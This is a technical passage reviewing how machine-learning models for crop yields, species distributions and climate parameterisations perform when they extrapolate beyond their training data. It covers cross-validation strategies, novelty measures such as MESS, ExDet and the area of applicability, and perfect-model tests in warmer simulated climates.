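Sweet, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Validation Strategy Impacts the Performance and Interpretation of Machine Learning Models*, trained random forests on maize yields simulated by a process-based crop model. The forests used 37 climate inputs to predict how far each year's yield departed from the local trend. Random cross-validation gave an R² of 0.82. The R² was 0.43 on years that the researchers had set aside from the start, 0.57 on two regions that they had also set aside, and 0.40 when both the years and the regions were new. With yields from a second crop model, random cross-validation gave an R² of 0.62, and the R² on new years and regions was 0.25.

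Using random folds was also misleading about which inputs affect yields. Sunlight in the third month before sowing ranked fifth in importance, although weather before sowing can affect the simulated crop only through the soil. When the folds grouped similar climates together, this input fell to the bottom third. Removing all three inputs for that month slightly improved predictions for new years and regions.

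Sweet and colleagues then used each type of fold to tune the forests and select their inputs. Folds based on climate or consecutive years produced models with a median R² of 0.42 on new years and regions, compared with 0.37 for random folds. Folds based on map regions produced worse models than random folds, so blocking does not always help.

Blocked scores can also be too pessimistic. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* repeated an earlier simulation and confirmed that spatial blocking severely overestimates a map's error when the training points are scattered evenly or at random across the map. Random folds better match the task of predicting between such points.

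### Plant growth in a changed climate

Blocks on the map may still test a model in familiar conditions. Reimers, ElGhawi and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Machine Learning Models in Extrapolating to a Changing Climate*, compared new places with a new climate. Their simulated truth was a formula for gross primary production (GPP), the carbon that plants take up through photosynthesis:

GPP = εmax(CO₂) × PAR × fPAR × fTmin × fVPD × fSM + ε.

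PAR is the sunlight that plants can use, and fPAR describes the state of the vegetation. The next three factors represent stress from low temperatures, dry air and dry soil. εmax is the efficiency of photosynthesis, which depends on carbon dioxide, and ε is random noise. In extreme weather, fPAR and the stress factors level off, but PAR and εmax do not.

The inputs came from an Earth system model's simulations of the past and future. The training data ran from 1850 to the present, and the sites were on different continents but in a similar climate zone. Reimers and colleagues added surface wind speed as an input, although it is not in the formula. Each of the four co-authors built a model without knowing which input was which. The models were a linear model, a standard neural network, an LSTM and an attention-based network, which learns how much weight to give each part of its input.

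They scored the models with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's total squared error to the total squared error from always predicting the mean of the true values. It uses the same scale as R², so predicting the mean scores 0, and it has no lower limit. The normalised version, NNSE = 1/(2 − NSE), lies between 0 and 1, and predicting the mean scores 0.5. Converting it back with NSE = 2 − 1/NNSE makes the results easier to interpret.

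| Test | NNSE | NSE |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation, all four models | above 0.9 | above 0.89 |
| Sites on other continents, all four models | above 0.7 | above 0.57 |
| Changed climate, three of the four models | below 0.6 | below 0.33 |
| Always predicting the mean | 0.5 | 0 |

Reimers and colleagues say the three models had virtually no skill in the changed climate. A model scoring just below the limit of 0.6 would still have about a third less squared error than predicting the mean, so this description is accurate only if the scores were well below 0.6. The study is a conference abstract and gives no exact scores. In late November 2026, the publication list in the Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry's *Adapting Machine Learning for Earth Systems* did not include a full paper.

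To find out why the models failed, the researchers examined how strongly the predictions responded to small changes in each input. Most models responded about as strongly as the formula does where none of its factors has levelled off. The researchers concluded that the networks had not learned the levelling off. This can cause large errors because the formula multiplies its factors. For example, if the temperature factor rises steadily from 0 at −8 °C to 1 at 12 °C and then stays at 1, a model that continues the rise gives 1.2 at 16 °C, which makes the predicted carbon uptake 20% too high. If the model makes the same error in all three stress factors, the prediction is 73% too high.

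The LSTM extrapolated best. Reimers and colleagues attribute this to its built-in maximum output, which forces its predictions to level off. This is plausible, but there was only one LSTM, and it differed from the other models in more than its maximum. The simulated plants could also respond to conditions in earlier years, and an LSTM's memory may help it capture those responses. Comparing LSTMs with and without a limit on their output would separate the two explanations.

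An LSTM did much worse in *Tabular Foundation Models as Emulators for Forecasting Terrestrial Ecosystem Dynamics* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Wang, Li and colleagues trained emulators, fast imitations of a slower model, on a process-based simulation of the world's vegetation under present-day conditions. They compared an LSTM, a Transformer (a network based on attention) and TabPFN-3.5, a model pretrained on artificial tables that uses the training cases as examples without adjusting its weights. The table gives the root mean square error in plant biomass after 40 years, in kilograms of carbon per square metre, at 1,858 forest sites not in the training data.

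| Model | Present-day conditions | 2060, low emissions | 2060, high emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| LSTM | 0.5 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| Transformer | 0.9 | 2.4 | 6.2 |

The LSTM was the most accurate model at unseen sites under present-day conditions and the least accurate in both future scenarios. It predicts each year's change and adds up 40 of them, so the total can drift far even if each change is bounded. TabPFN-3.5 did better mainly because its predictions changed little with the climate. Under high emissions, simulated biomass grew by 2.3 kg. TabPFN-3.5 predicted a gain of 0.4 kg, and the other two models predicted losses of about 3 kg.

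The LSTM results in the table average the predictions of three versions that differed only in the random choices made during training. Their errors across all the unseen present-day sites in the dataset were almost identical, from 0.515 to 0.529, so a researcher would have had almost no basis for choosing between them on present-day accuracy. At the forest sites in 2060 under high emissions, their errors ranged from 3.7 to 9.6. The changed climate may not account for all of the increase in error, because the future weather came from a climate model and the present-day weather was based on observations.

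### Estimated and actual accuracy for 50 species

Santini and colleagues created 50 virtual species, so cross-validation scores can be compared directly with actual accuracy, both now and in 2050. They varied the number of records from 10 to 1,000 and the number of relevant and irrelevant climate inputs. In some set-ups, human pressure kept a species out of part of its suitable area, or the records covered only part of the climate range in which it lived. They sampled 500 of the 7,560 possible combinations of settings. They tested each model ten times on a random fifth of the data (the random estimate), and also divided the study area into a three-by-three grid and tested on each block in turn (the blocked estimate).

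Estimates from random cross-validation were consistently above the usual standards for a useful model (an AUC of 0.7 and a true skill statistic of 0.5). Actual accuracy was lower, especially in 2050. Estimates from blocked cross-validation were more realistic on average. Their AUC was slightly too high for the present and about right for 2050, while their true skill statistic was slightly too low for both.

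These averages combine overestimates and underestimates. When records were plentiful and unbiased, inputs were relevant and species occupied all their suitable area, the random estimates were about right and the blocked ones were too low. When records were few, inputs were irrelevant and assumptions were violated, actual accuracy dropped considerably, but the random estimates stayed high and the blocked ones showed no clear change. So a blocked score did not reliably distinguish a good model from a bad one.

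Irrelevant inputs lowered the blocked cross-validation scores, as they should. But the scores rose when a species occupied less of its suitable area or when the records covered a narrower range of climates. For example, if people have recorded a bird only in the cooler half of its range, the records in every test block come from that half too, so a model that wrongly excludes the warmer half will appear accurate.

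The random estimates responded even less to real differences in quality. Irrelevant inputs slightly raised the estimates while lowering actual accuracy in 2050. The number of records had little effect on the estimates but was one of the strongest influences on actual accuracy, which levelled off at about 200 to 500 records.

Of the 92 papers in Santini and colleagues' review that projected species distribution models to another period, 94% used random validation and 3% used spatially separate data. More than half started with every available climate variable without a biological reason. *Paintings predict the distribution of species* links the use of such standard inputs to global online databases.

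### What blocks can and cannot repair

Holding out blocks of data can reduce the advantage a model gets from nearby records and expose some faults in extrapolation. Suppose a researcher holds out the butterfly sites above 10 °C. A decision tree trained on the cooler sites predicts at most about 20 butterflies in the held-out block, where the true number rises to 24. The tree's predictions level off too soon, a fault that random folds would hardly show. A straight line predicts the block perfectly, but it would do so whether the truth were f or g. The blocked test can therefore rule out the tree, but it cannot show that the line will be right at 16 °C.

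Averaging scores over blocks can also hide the most useful one. Roberts and colleagues point out that the more closely one fold resembles the conditions of interest, the less the others do. For a forecast of warming, the score on the warmest block is more informative than an average that includes the coldest.

Holding out blocks of unfamiliar conditions doesn't remove the influence of neighbouring places either. In models of Douglas fir in western North America, Roberts and colleagues found that holding out certain climates reduced accuracy much less than holding out large regions. Places with different climates can be close together, so holding out a climate may leave nearby places in the training data. Accuracy also kept falling as the held-out regions grew well beyond 220 km, the distance at which the model's errors were practically uncorrelated. Roberts and colleagues suspect that competition,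 disease and local adaptation differ between distant regions, and that climate had been a proxy for them in the model.

Some data cannot be divided into independent blocks. If outcomes are correlated over more than half the width of the study area, every block will resemble its neighbours. Roberts and colleagues also warn that blocking does not account for future changes in the correlations between inputs or in the interactions between species. For example, no way of dividing the existing records can show the effect of a new parasite that reaches the butterflies after the survey.

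## Can distance from the training data show where predictions fail?

Researchers can measure how novel conditions are without knowing the outcomes under them, because a novelty measure only compares new inputs with the training inputs. They can already do this for the projected climate of 2100. Errors tend to grow with distance from the training data, but predictions at the same distance can be perfect or very bad.

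### How distance limits the error

Suppose that a model's prediction differs from the true response function by e at the nearest training point, and that a new place lies at distance d from that point. Between the two, the true outcome changes by at most Ld, where L is the fastest rate at which it can change per unit of distance. The prediction changes by at most Md, where M is the same limit for the model. In the worst case the truth and the prediction move apart, and both changes add to the original error:

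error at the new place ≤ e + Ld + Md = e + (L + M)d.

For the invented butterfly, L is 2 per °C whether the true function is f, which keeps rising above 12 °C, or g, which falls. The table compares two models that are exactly right up to 12 °C. The new site is at 16 °C, so d is 4 °C.

| Model above 12 °C | M | Largest possible error | Error if f is true | Error if g is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
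| Continues the line | 2 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Stays at 24 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The straight line is either exactly right or as wrong as the bound allows. Holding the prediction at the last value halves the worst-case error but makes the prediction wrong under both functions.

With real data, L is unknown, and the steepest slope between training points gives only a lower limit because the true curve may be steeper elsewhere. In a simulation, L can be calculated from the formula. The fertiliser curve never rises faster than 0.56 per unit of dose beyond the training data, so a model that keeps predicting its last value can be off by at most 8.9 at a dose of 20. Its actual error there is 2.42, so the bound is correct but loose. For a virtual species with abrupt limits, like those of Qiao and colleagues, there is no bound because the true value jumps from 1 to 0.

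In *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025) designed a network that gives a bound of this kind with each prediction. They can restrict how fast parts of the network change, but they have to assume a value of L for the truth. If that value is too low, the real error can exceed the bound, and they measured how often this happened. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) replaces L + M with the rate at which the error changes. This rate can be much smaller than L + M (it is zero for the straight line if f is true), but it is no easier to know.

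### Six measures of novelty

The distance in the bound can be any distance for which L and M hold. Ecologists have proposed several, and a place that is novel by one distance may not be novel by another.

The multivariate environmental similarity surface, or MESS, scores each input separately. Within the training range, the score is twice the percentage of training values that are further from the median on the same side, so it is 100 at the median and close to 0 at the edges. Outside the range the score is negative, and −30 means that the value is past the edge by 30% of the range. A place's overall score is the lowest of its input scores. MESS therefore can't detect new combinations of values that are each within their training range.

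Environmental overlap, which Zurell and colleagues proposed in their grouse study, does detect new combinations of inputs. It divides each input's range into bins and marks a place as novel if no training point has the same combination of bins. The result is only yes or no, and it depends on the number of bins. Six inputs with five bins each make 15,625 combinations, and 1,000 survey sites can cover at most 6.4% of them.

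*Constraints on interpretation of ecological niche models by limited environmental ranges* introduced mobility-oriented parity (MOP), which averages the distances from a new place to the nearest portion of the training data, for example the nearest 10%. All places beyond the range of any input get the same value, so MOP cannot distinguish a place slightly hotter than the training data from one that is far hotter. MOP also rescales the distances by their range in the prediction area, so enlarging that area can change a place's score.

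ExDet (extrapolation detection) first checks whether any input is outside its range in the training data. If so, it adds up how far each input is outside, as a share of its range, and makes the total negative. Otherwise, it calculates the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the training data, which counts a step against the correlation between inputs as longer than an equal step along it. It divides this distance by the largest one in the training data, so a value above 1 means a novel combination of inputs. Because ExDet measures from the centre, it misses gaps inside the data. If the surveys covered only cold and hot places, it would not flag a mild place between them.

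The last two measures use the nearest training point instead of the centre, so they can detect gaps. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, multiply each input by its importance in the fitted model. They then calculate a dissimilarity index, which is the distance to the nearest training point divided by the average distance between training points. The weighting is consistent with the bound, because distance matters little in a direction in which the outcome hardly changes. However, the importance is estimated from the training data, where a model can attribute the effect of one input to another that is correlated with it. The distances also depend on how the inputs are scaled. For example, taking the logarithm of rainfall changes the distances but leaves a random forest's predictions essentially unchanged.

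Shape uses no importance weights, so its value does not depend on the model. For a new place p and training points t₁, t₂ and so on, it is

S = 100 × (smallest Mahalanobis distance from p to any t) / A,

where A is the average Mahalanobis distance from the training points to their centre. With two inputs, the distance between two points is

√[(a² + b² − 2rab)/(1 − r²)],

where a and b are the differences in the two inputs, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the inputs in training.

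In the earlier chart of temperature and rainfall, the surveyed places range from 2 to 12 °C and from 600 to 2,000 mm. Suppose the standard deviations are 2.5 °C and 350 mm, the correlation is −0.8, and the surveyed place nearest to the novel combination of 11 °C and 1,900 mm has 8.5 °C and 1,550 mm. The two differ by one standard deviation in each variable, and with this correlation the distance between them is √(3.6/0.36), or 3.16. If the data are roughly normally distributed, A is about 1.25, which gives S = 253.

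A hot, dry place with 14 °C and 350 mm might have its nearest neighbour at 11.5 °C and 700 mm. The differences are equally large, but they follow the correlation between temperature and rainfall, so the distance is only √(0.4/0.36), or 1.05, and S is 84. The table also gives MESS and ExDet values, assuming that 4% of the surveyed places have more than 1,900 mm of rain and that the most extreme one is at a Mahalanobis distance of 3 from the centre.

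| Measure | 11 °C, 1,900 mm | 14 °C, 350 mm |
|---|---|---|
| MESS (novel below 0) | 8 | −20 |
| ExDet (novel below 0 or above 1) | 1.7 | −0.38 |
| Shape (the user chooses the limit) | 253 | 84 |

With a limit of 100, Shape would accept the hot, dry place and reject the warm, wet one, and MESS would do the opposite. The dissimilarity index would be the same for both if their nearest neighbours stayed the same, because it ignores the correlation.

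The best measure depends partly on the model. For a linear regression with the correct formula, the expected squared error is proportional to 1 + D², where D is the Mahalanobis distance from the centre. The typical error is therefore about 1.7 times as large at the warm, wet place as at the hot, dry one, although only the hot, dry place is outside the training ranges. A random forest doesn't continue trends beyond its training data, so its error depends more on how much the true value differs from its value at the nearest training points.

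### Setting distant predictions to zero

*Data from: How far can I extrapolate my species distribution model?* (Velazco, Rose and colleagues, 2023) compares all six measures on 760 virtual species. Each species has a bell-shaped niche in two principal components of 19 climate variables. About half the niches are broad and half are narrow. Some species live wherever the climate suits them, while others are out of equilibrium, meaning they are missing from part of their suitable area. The researchers sampled either 20 or 100 presences of each species.

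They fitted six algorithms to each sample, producing 4,560 models. The algorithms were generalised linear models, generalised additive models, Gaussian processes, Maxent, random forests and support vector machines, which base their predictions on a selection of the training points. Each model predicted suitability in 584,521 cells across the world, and the researchers compared the predictions with the true niche. They then used each novelty measure to truncate the predictions, setting to 0 any that the measure classed as too distant from the training data.

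The models predicted poorly even though their inputs were the two components that define the niches, with an average root mean square error of 0.248 on a scale from 0 to 1. Truncation reduced the average error to 0.119 and helped with every measure the researchers used. MESS, environmental overlap, MOP and ExDet gave similar improvements, and the dissimilarity index did about as well or worse. Shape did best most often, but the researchers tried limits from 20 to 300 and used the true niche to pick the best one, which depended on how broad the niche was and whether the species was in equilibrium. Nobody knows the true niche of a real species, so nobody can pick the limit that way in practice.

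The improvement may also come more from geography than from the novelty measures. Most of the world is unsuitable for any one species, so 0 is usually a good guess for a distant cell. Replacing a prediction p with 0 reduces the error wherever the true suitability is less than p/2. Suppose a model predicts 0.4 in 1,000 distant cells, where the true suitability is either 0.8 or 0.

| | Narrow niche | Broad niche |
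|---|---|---|
| Distant cells that suit the species | 20 | 500 |
| Error with the model's predictions | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Error after truncation | 0.11 | 0.57 |

Truncation helps here whenever fewer than a quarter of the distant cells are suitable. But in the suitable cells, it raises the error from 0.4 to 0.8 for both species. Those cells matter most to someone looking for places where a species could survive in a warmer climate.

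A map of zeros would be a useful comparison because it requires no data or measure of distance. If a species had a suitability of 0.5 in 4% of the world's cells and 0 elsewhere, this map would have an error of 0.10, lower than the average after truncation. Truncating the same number of cells at random would show whether it matters which cells the measures select.

The average errors do not show how much of the improvement comes from unsuitable land, but the best limits for Shape suggest that a large part does. Strict limits worked best for narrow niches, where 0 is nearly always right, and looser limits worked best for broad niches, where truncation removes more real habitat. The dataset contains a file of errors inside and outside the niche, which could help settle this. The result does not apply to outcomes that are rarely zero. For example, truncating the fertiliser predictions beyond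 a dose of 4 would be far worse than continuing them in any sensible way.

### Where does a cross-validation score apply?

Meyer and Pebesma use distance from the training data to decide which part of a map a cross-validation score applies to, so they don't have to guess the outcome in distant places. They call this part the area of applicability.

The boundary of the area of applicability is based on the cross-validation folds. For each training point, the method finds the nearest training point in a different fold and calculates the dissimilarity index from that distance. This measures how different the point was from the data used to train the model when cross-validation tested it there. The threshold is the largest of these values after removing outliers, defined as values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile. A new place is inside the area if its index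 is no higher than the threshold. The 2020 preprint, *Predicting into unknown space?*, instead looked for the best threshold by trying several on simulated data.

They tested the method on maps of Europe with a simulated outcome, which depended on two principal components of six climate variables through bell-shaped curves with 81 different settings. For each setting, they drew three random samples of 25, 50, 75 and 100 sites, which made 972 tasks. In each task, they trained a random forest on all 19 available climate variables and predicted the outcome across the continent. The true error matched the cross-validation error on average inside the area of applicability, but was much larger outside it.

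In one task with 50 sites, the cross-validation error was 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area, 0.44 outside it, and 0.10 over the whole map. These figures imply that about 3% of the map lay outside the area and accounted for roughly half of the total squared error. The index correlated with the true error at 0.71, or 0.62 without the importance weights. The spread of predictions across the forest's trees, a common measure of uncertainty, did not follow the pattern of the errors. Beyond the training range every tree predicts a constant, so the spread doesn't grow with distance.

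The area where an error estimate applies depends on the folds used. In another test, Meyer and Pebesma placed 500 sites in 50 tight clusters. Random folds gave an estimated error of 0.019, and the true error in the corresponding area was 0.022. Holding out whole clusters gave an estimate of 0.036 for a considerably larger area, where the true error was 0.046. A low error estimate from random folds can therefore be about right, but only for places very similar to the training sites.

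The index was much less useful for ranking places inside the area. Meyer and Pebesma used cross-validation to convert it into an expected error for each place, which explained on average only 21% of the variation in the true error across the 972 tasks. The test conditions they chose were also favourable, because the climate variables fully determined the outcome and most errors came from gaps in the data. If an important input were missing, a place could be inside the area and still have a large error. A prediction outside the area can also be accurate by luck, for example near a species' optimum. Meyer and Pebesma therefore describe the area as a precondition for reliable predictions but not a guarantee.

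### Tests from 2025 and 2026

A place with one similar training point can have the same dissimilarity index as a place with fifty. *Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts the training points whose distance from a new place is within the threshold. An older measure, the percentage of data nearby, is similar, and *dsmextra* (Bouchet, Miller and colleagues, 2020) provides software that calculates it along with ExDet.

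Schumacher and colleagues tested their count on a simulated outcome in Europe, using 100 sites placed either at random or in ten clusters. Predictions were generally more accurate where the count was higher, and the count provided information that the distance alone did not. The simulation also provides another test of the area of applicability. The table gives root mean square errors.

| Sites | Cross-validation | True, inside the area | True, whole map |
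|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.05 | 0.044 | 0.10 |
| Clustered | 0.11 | 0.078 | 0.11 |

With random sites, the cross-validation score is a good estimate of performance within the area but a poor one for the whole map. With clustered sites, it is too pessimistic for the area and happens to match the whole map, although the folds were designed to imitate the distances in the prediction task. The evidence is limited because there was only one sample of each kind and the response curves had the same settings as in Meyer and Pebesma's single-task example.

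*Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* repeated its test 100 times, using a random forest to predict simulated forest biomass in the Amazon basin from 28 inputs. When the training points and the map were in separate regions, every type of cross-validation underestimated the true error, including folds designed to match the prediction distances. Restricting the comparison to the area of applicability brought the estimates closer to the true error, but left the error in the rest of the map unknown.

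For deep networks that take satellite images, distances between raw pixel values mean little because a small shift of the image can change them all. *Area of Applicability for Deep Learning* (Görgen, Heilig and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring distance between the network's internal representations of the images instead. This could be risky if the network has learned to ignore a feature that matters in new conditions, because two very different images could then have similar representations.

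Engineers can sometimes measure how quickly a model's errors grow with distance from the training data, because they can run a detailed simulator beyond the training range. *Physics-Guided Spectral Parametric Reduced-Order Modeling for Transient Prediction of Controlled Dynamical Systems* (2026) does this for a fast approximate model of a power system in which a mixture of helium and xenon circulates in a closed loop. A curve fitted to the errors from a few extra runs outside the training range predicts the error further out. Errors generally increased with distance, but reliability also depended on whether the system stayed in the same physical regime, with the same dominant patterns of behaviour.

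The butterfly example shows why the regime matters. If g is true, a straight-line model is off by 4 at 13 °C and by 8 at 14 °C. Extrapolating from the errors at two test sites with those temperatures would correctly predict an error of 16 at 16 °C. But if the numbers started to fall only above 15 °C, the model would have no error at either site, and a curve fitted to those results would wrongly predict no error at 16 °C or above.

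## How do climate scientists test models on a warmer world?

Climate scientists have no observations of the future, so they test predictions with a climate model, a process-based model that computes the movement of air, water and heat from physical equations. In a perfect-model test, they treat one of its simulations as reality. They train a statistical model on the simulated past, then compare its predictions with the simulated future. "Perfect" means only that the simulation counts as the truth in the test, however well it matches the real climate.

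### Adding local detail to coarse projections

Global climate models typically divide the atmosphere into cells about 130 km wide, so a valley and the mountains around it can fall into the same cell. Downscaling turns this coarse output into local detail. Regional climate models do this by solving the physical equations on a finer grid over a limited area, but doubling the resolution takes roughly ten times as much computation. A method that takes less computation is to fit a statistical model to the past relationship between large-scale weather and local measurements, then apply it to projections. This works only if the fitted relationship still holds in a warmer climate.

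Rampal, González-Abad and colleagues (2026), in *CORDEX-ML-Bench*, tested this with 40 machine-learning set-ups in the European Alps, New Zealand and southern Africa. The machine-learning models had to predict the daily rainfall and maximum temperature that regional climate models had simulated on a grid of about 10 km. Their inputs were temperature, humidity, wind and pressure from the same simulations, averaged over cells about 200 km wide. One version of the test used training data from only 1961–1980, to imitate a model fitted to past observations. The other also included training data from 2080–2099.

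Models trained only on the past systematically underestimated future climate change, and those trained on both past and future periods did considerably better. The models trained on both periods also had twice as many years of data, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of covering the future climate.

A small error in a fitted relationship can cause such an underestimate. Suppose the temperature in a valley rises by 1 °C whenever the average over the coarse cell does, but a model predicts a rise of only 0.8 °C. If the cell's temperature stayed within 2 °C of its long-term average in the past, the model's errors never exceeded 0.4 °C and cancelled out over time. After the cell warms by 4 °C, the model predicts only 3.2 °C of warming in the valley, and its predictions are too cool on nearly every day.

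The test is easier than real use in one respect, because the coarse inputs come from the same simulation as the local detail. In practice, the inputs would come from a global model, whose large-scale weather differs from the regional model's. Rampal and colleagues chose the easier setting to separate errors in downscaling from errors caused by this mismatch. *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches* (2026) uses the same setup and states that it assesses only how well a model reproduces the step from coarse to fine.

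If a regional simulation of the future already exists, researchers can train on it. *Machine Learning for Climate Downscaling in CORDEX* (2026) notes that this prepares a model better for warmer climates but passes on the regional model's biases. *Generative AI-Downscaling of Large Ensembles Project Unprecedented Future Droughts* (2025) describes a model trained on the global model that warms most in response to greenhouse gases, among those with regional simulations available, and then applied to 20 global models. Most of the other models' futures should then lie within the training conditions. Qiao and colleagues' virtual species showed a similar effect, with training on more regions turning extrapolation into interpolation.

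### Learning the effect of clouds

Many clouds are far smaller than the grid cells of a global climate model. These models therefore use parameterisations, formulas that estimate the combined effect of small-scale processes from the average conditions in each cell. A convection parameterisation, for example, estimates how much rising moist air heats and dries each level of the atmosphere. These formulas are a major source of uncertainty in climate projections. A learned parameterisation replaces them with a machine-learning model, usually trained on a simulation with grid cells small enough to represent the clouds directly.

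O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018) ran an early test in a warmer climate in *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*. They simulated a simplified, ocean-covered planet without seasons and trained a random forest to imitate a conventional convection parameterisation. The forest predicted the heating and moistening at each of 21 levels from the temperature and humidity at those levels and the surface pressure. It explained 82% of the variation in the climate it was trained on, which had an average temperature of 15 °C. When the forest replaced the conventional parameterisation in the climate model, the model still simulated average and extreme rainfall correctly.

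O'Gorman and Dwyer then made the planet 6.5 °C warmer by trapping more heat in its atmosphere. The forest trained on the cooler climate had no skill within about 25° of the equator, and the simulated changes in tropical rainfall were much too large. But a forest trained only on the warm climate worked well in the cooler one, except near the poles, where convection has little effect.

This asymmetry arises because a planet contains a range of climates. Suppose average air temperature runs from −15 °C at the poles to 27 °C at the equator on the cool planet, and from −5 °C to 33 °C on the warm one. A model trained on the cool planet has no data for 27 to 33 °C, the temperatures found in much of the warm planet's tropics. A model trained on the warm planet lacks only −15 to −5 °C, because conditions like those in the cool planet's tropics also exist on the warm planet, further from the equator.

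O'Gorman and Dwyer checked this explanation by removing everything within 25° of the equator from the warm training data. The resulting forest failed in the warm tropics, as expected, but still predicted convection well in the tropics of the cool planet. They also estimated where the forest trained on the cool planet should start to fail, by finding the latitude at which the warm planet is as hot as the cool planet's equator. This gave 19° near the surface and 24° higher up, close to the observed limit.

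Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018), in *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*, found much the same with a nine-layer neural network. Their planet was also covered by ocean, but the simulation they treated as the truth was more detailed, with a small cloud simulation inside every cell of the global model. In a five-year simulation, the network reproduced the climate it was trained on. When they made the sea 4 °C warmer, the band of strong heating in the tropics blurred and unrealistic patterns appeared lower in the atmosphere. A network trained only on the warmer planet gave realistic results at the equator of the original one but failed at its poles, which were colder than anywhere in the training data.

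Rasp and colleagues trained a third network on half a year of data from each climate. It worked in both, and also in intermediate climates it had not been trained on, with the sea 1, 2 or 3 °C warmer. They concluded that the network could interpolate between climates but not extrapolate far beyond them. Both studies note that their simulated planets lacked El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, which might have widened the range of the training data.

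### Inputs that keep their old range

When warming takes a model's inputs outside their training range, researchers can look for inputs whose range does not change. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (Beucler, Gentine and colleagues, 2021; published in *Science Advances* in 2024) calls such inputs climate-invariant. Humidity is the clearest example. Specific humidity is the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air, and its maximum rises almost exponentially with temperature. Relative humidity is the actual amount as a share of that maximum. The table gives approximate values at sea level.

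| Air temperature | Maximum water vapour | Water vapour at 80% relative humidity |
|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 19.9 g/kg | 16.0 g/kg |
| 29 °C | 25.3 g/kg | 20.2 g/kg |
| 33 °C | 31.9 g/kg | 25.5 g/kg |

If the warmest training air is at 25 °C, specific humidity in the training data cannot exceed about 19.9 g/kg. Air at 33 °C and 80% relative humidity contains 25.5 g/kg, which is outside the training range of a model that uses specific humidity. A model that uses relative humidity receives the same value, 80%, in both climates. Relative humidity can hardly exceed 100% at any temperature, and in climate simulations its distribution within that limit changes little with warming.

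*Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection* (2020) had already used relative humidity for this reason. Beucler and colleagues transformed two more inputs. They replaced temperature with the buoyancy of a rising parcel of air, which determines whether convection can start. They also took the heat that evaporation carries from the surface and divided it by how far the air near the surface is from saturation. The result depends mostly on the wind.

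Their main test again used an ocean planet, with the sea either 4 °C colder or 4 °C warmer than in a reference simulation. The table gives the mean squared error, in W²/m⁴, of neural networks trained on one of these climates.

| Trained on | Tested on | Original inputs | Transformed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Cold | 172 | 169 |
| Warm | Warm | 362 | 355 |
| Cold | Warm | 2,167 | 422 |
| Warm | Cold | 386 | 199 |

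The transformations removed 81% of the squared error when a network trained on the cold climate was applied to the warm one. They barely affected accuracy within each climate, so a test on held-out data from the cold climate would have shown almost no benefit. In the tropics, where the original network failed worst, the relative humidity transformation alone cut the squared error to between a tenth and a fifth of its original value.

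The warm climate is harder to predict even for a network trained on it. *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends dividing a model's error by the error of the same kind of model trained on the test climate. With the original inputs, this ratio is 6.0 for models trained on the cold climate and tested on the warm one, and 2.2 for the reverse, which confirms the asymmetry that O'Gorman and Dwyer found. With the transformed inputs, the ratio is 1.2 in both directions.

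Beucler and colleagues ranked the transformations by how well they worked when extrapolating from the cold climate to the reference climate, so the results for the warm climate are a fair test of that choice. In their first experiments, transforming temperature alone seemed to make predictions worse, and it helped only after they had also transformed humidity, the input that changes most. If they had tested each transformation separately, they would have discarded a useful one.

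The method protects only against the changes it was designed for. When Beucler and colleagues moved from the warm ocean planet to an Earth-like one with continents, the transformations reduced the network's error only from 1,354 to 1,241, while a linear regression on the original inputs had an error of 507. The transformations may have helped so little partly because evaporation over land is limited by the available water, so it does not follow the rule they used for the ocean.

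Finding such inputs by hand also requires knowing the physics. In *CERA* (2025), a neural network learns them from data instead, and they work at least as well as the hand-made ones. The method needs inputs from the warmer climate, though not outcomes, so it still relies on a simulation of that climate.

### Running the learned part inside a climate model

Beucler and colleagues tested their networks offline, so every prediction started from correct conditions. In a running climate model, each prediction changes the temperature and humidity used as inputs at the next step. A small error can therefore push the simulated atmosphere outside the training range, where the next error may be larger.

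In *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering and evaluation* (November 2025), Germain, Balogh and colleagues tested whether relative humidity still helps under these conditions. They trained networks on present-day simulations to imitate the deep-convection formula of a global atmosphere model with real continents. They then replaced the formula with the networks and ran the model for five years with the sea 4 °C warmer. The table compares these runs with one that used the original formula.

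| Error with the sea 4 °C warmer | Specific humidity | Relative humidity |
|---|---|---|
| Average rainfall, mm per day | 0.976 | 0.845 |
| Heat radiated to space, W/m² | 4.98 | 3.72 |

In the present climate, the rainfall error with specific humidity was 0.651 mm per day, so switching to relative humidity removed about 40% of the increase in error that came with warming. Squared error fell by 25%, much less than the 81% in the offline test of Beucler and colleagues. The two percentages measure different things, and Germain and colleagues left the temperature input unchanged, but clearly only part of the offline gain remained. Specific humidity gave the more accurate pattern of sunlight at the top of the atmosphere. Germain and colleagues suspect that the version with relative humidity produced too much liquid cloud.

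They also trained a network on the warmer climate and ran it in the present one. It did better there than the network trained on the present climate did in the warmer one, so the asymmetry seen on the ocean planets also holds with continents and seasons.

All of these simulations ran for the full five years, but learned parameterisations often make a climate model crash. In *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations*, Lin, Bhouri and colleagues (2024) trained 330 networks for each of four sets of inputs on a simulated ocean planet, then ran them with the sea 4 °C warmer.

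| Inputs | Simulations that completed a year |
|---|---|
| Including specific humidity | 4.5% |
| Relative humidity instead | 13% |
| Relative humidity, plus wind, ozone and the sun's angle | 23% |
| Relative humidity, plus heating and moistening at the previous step | 14% |

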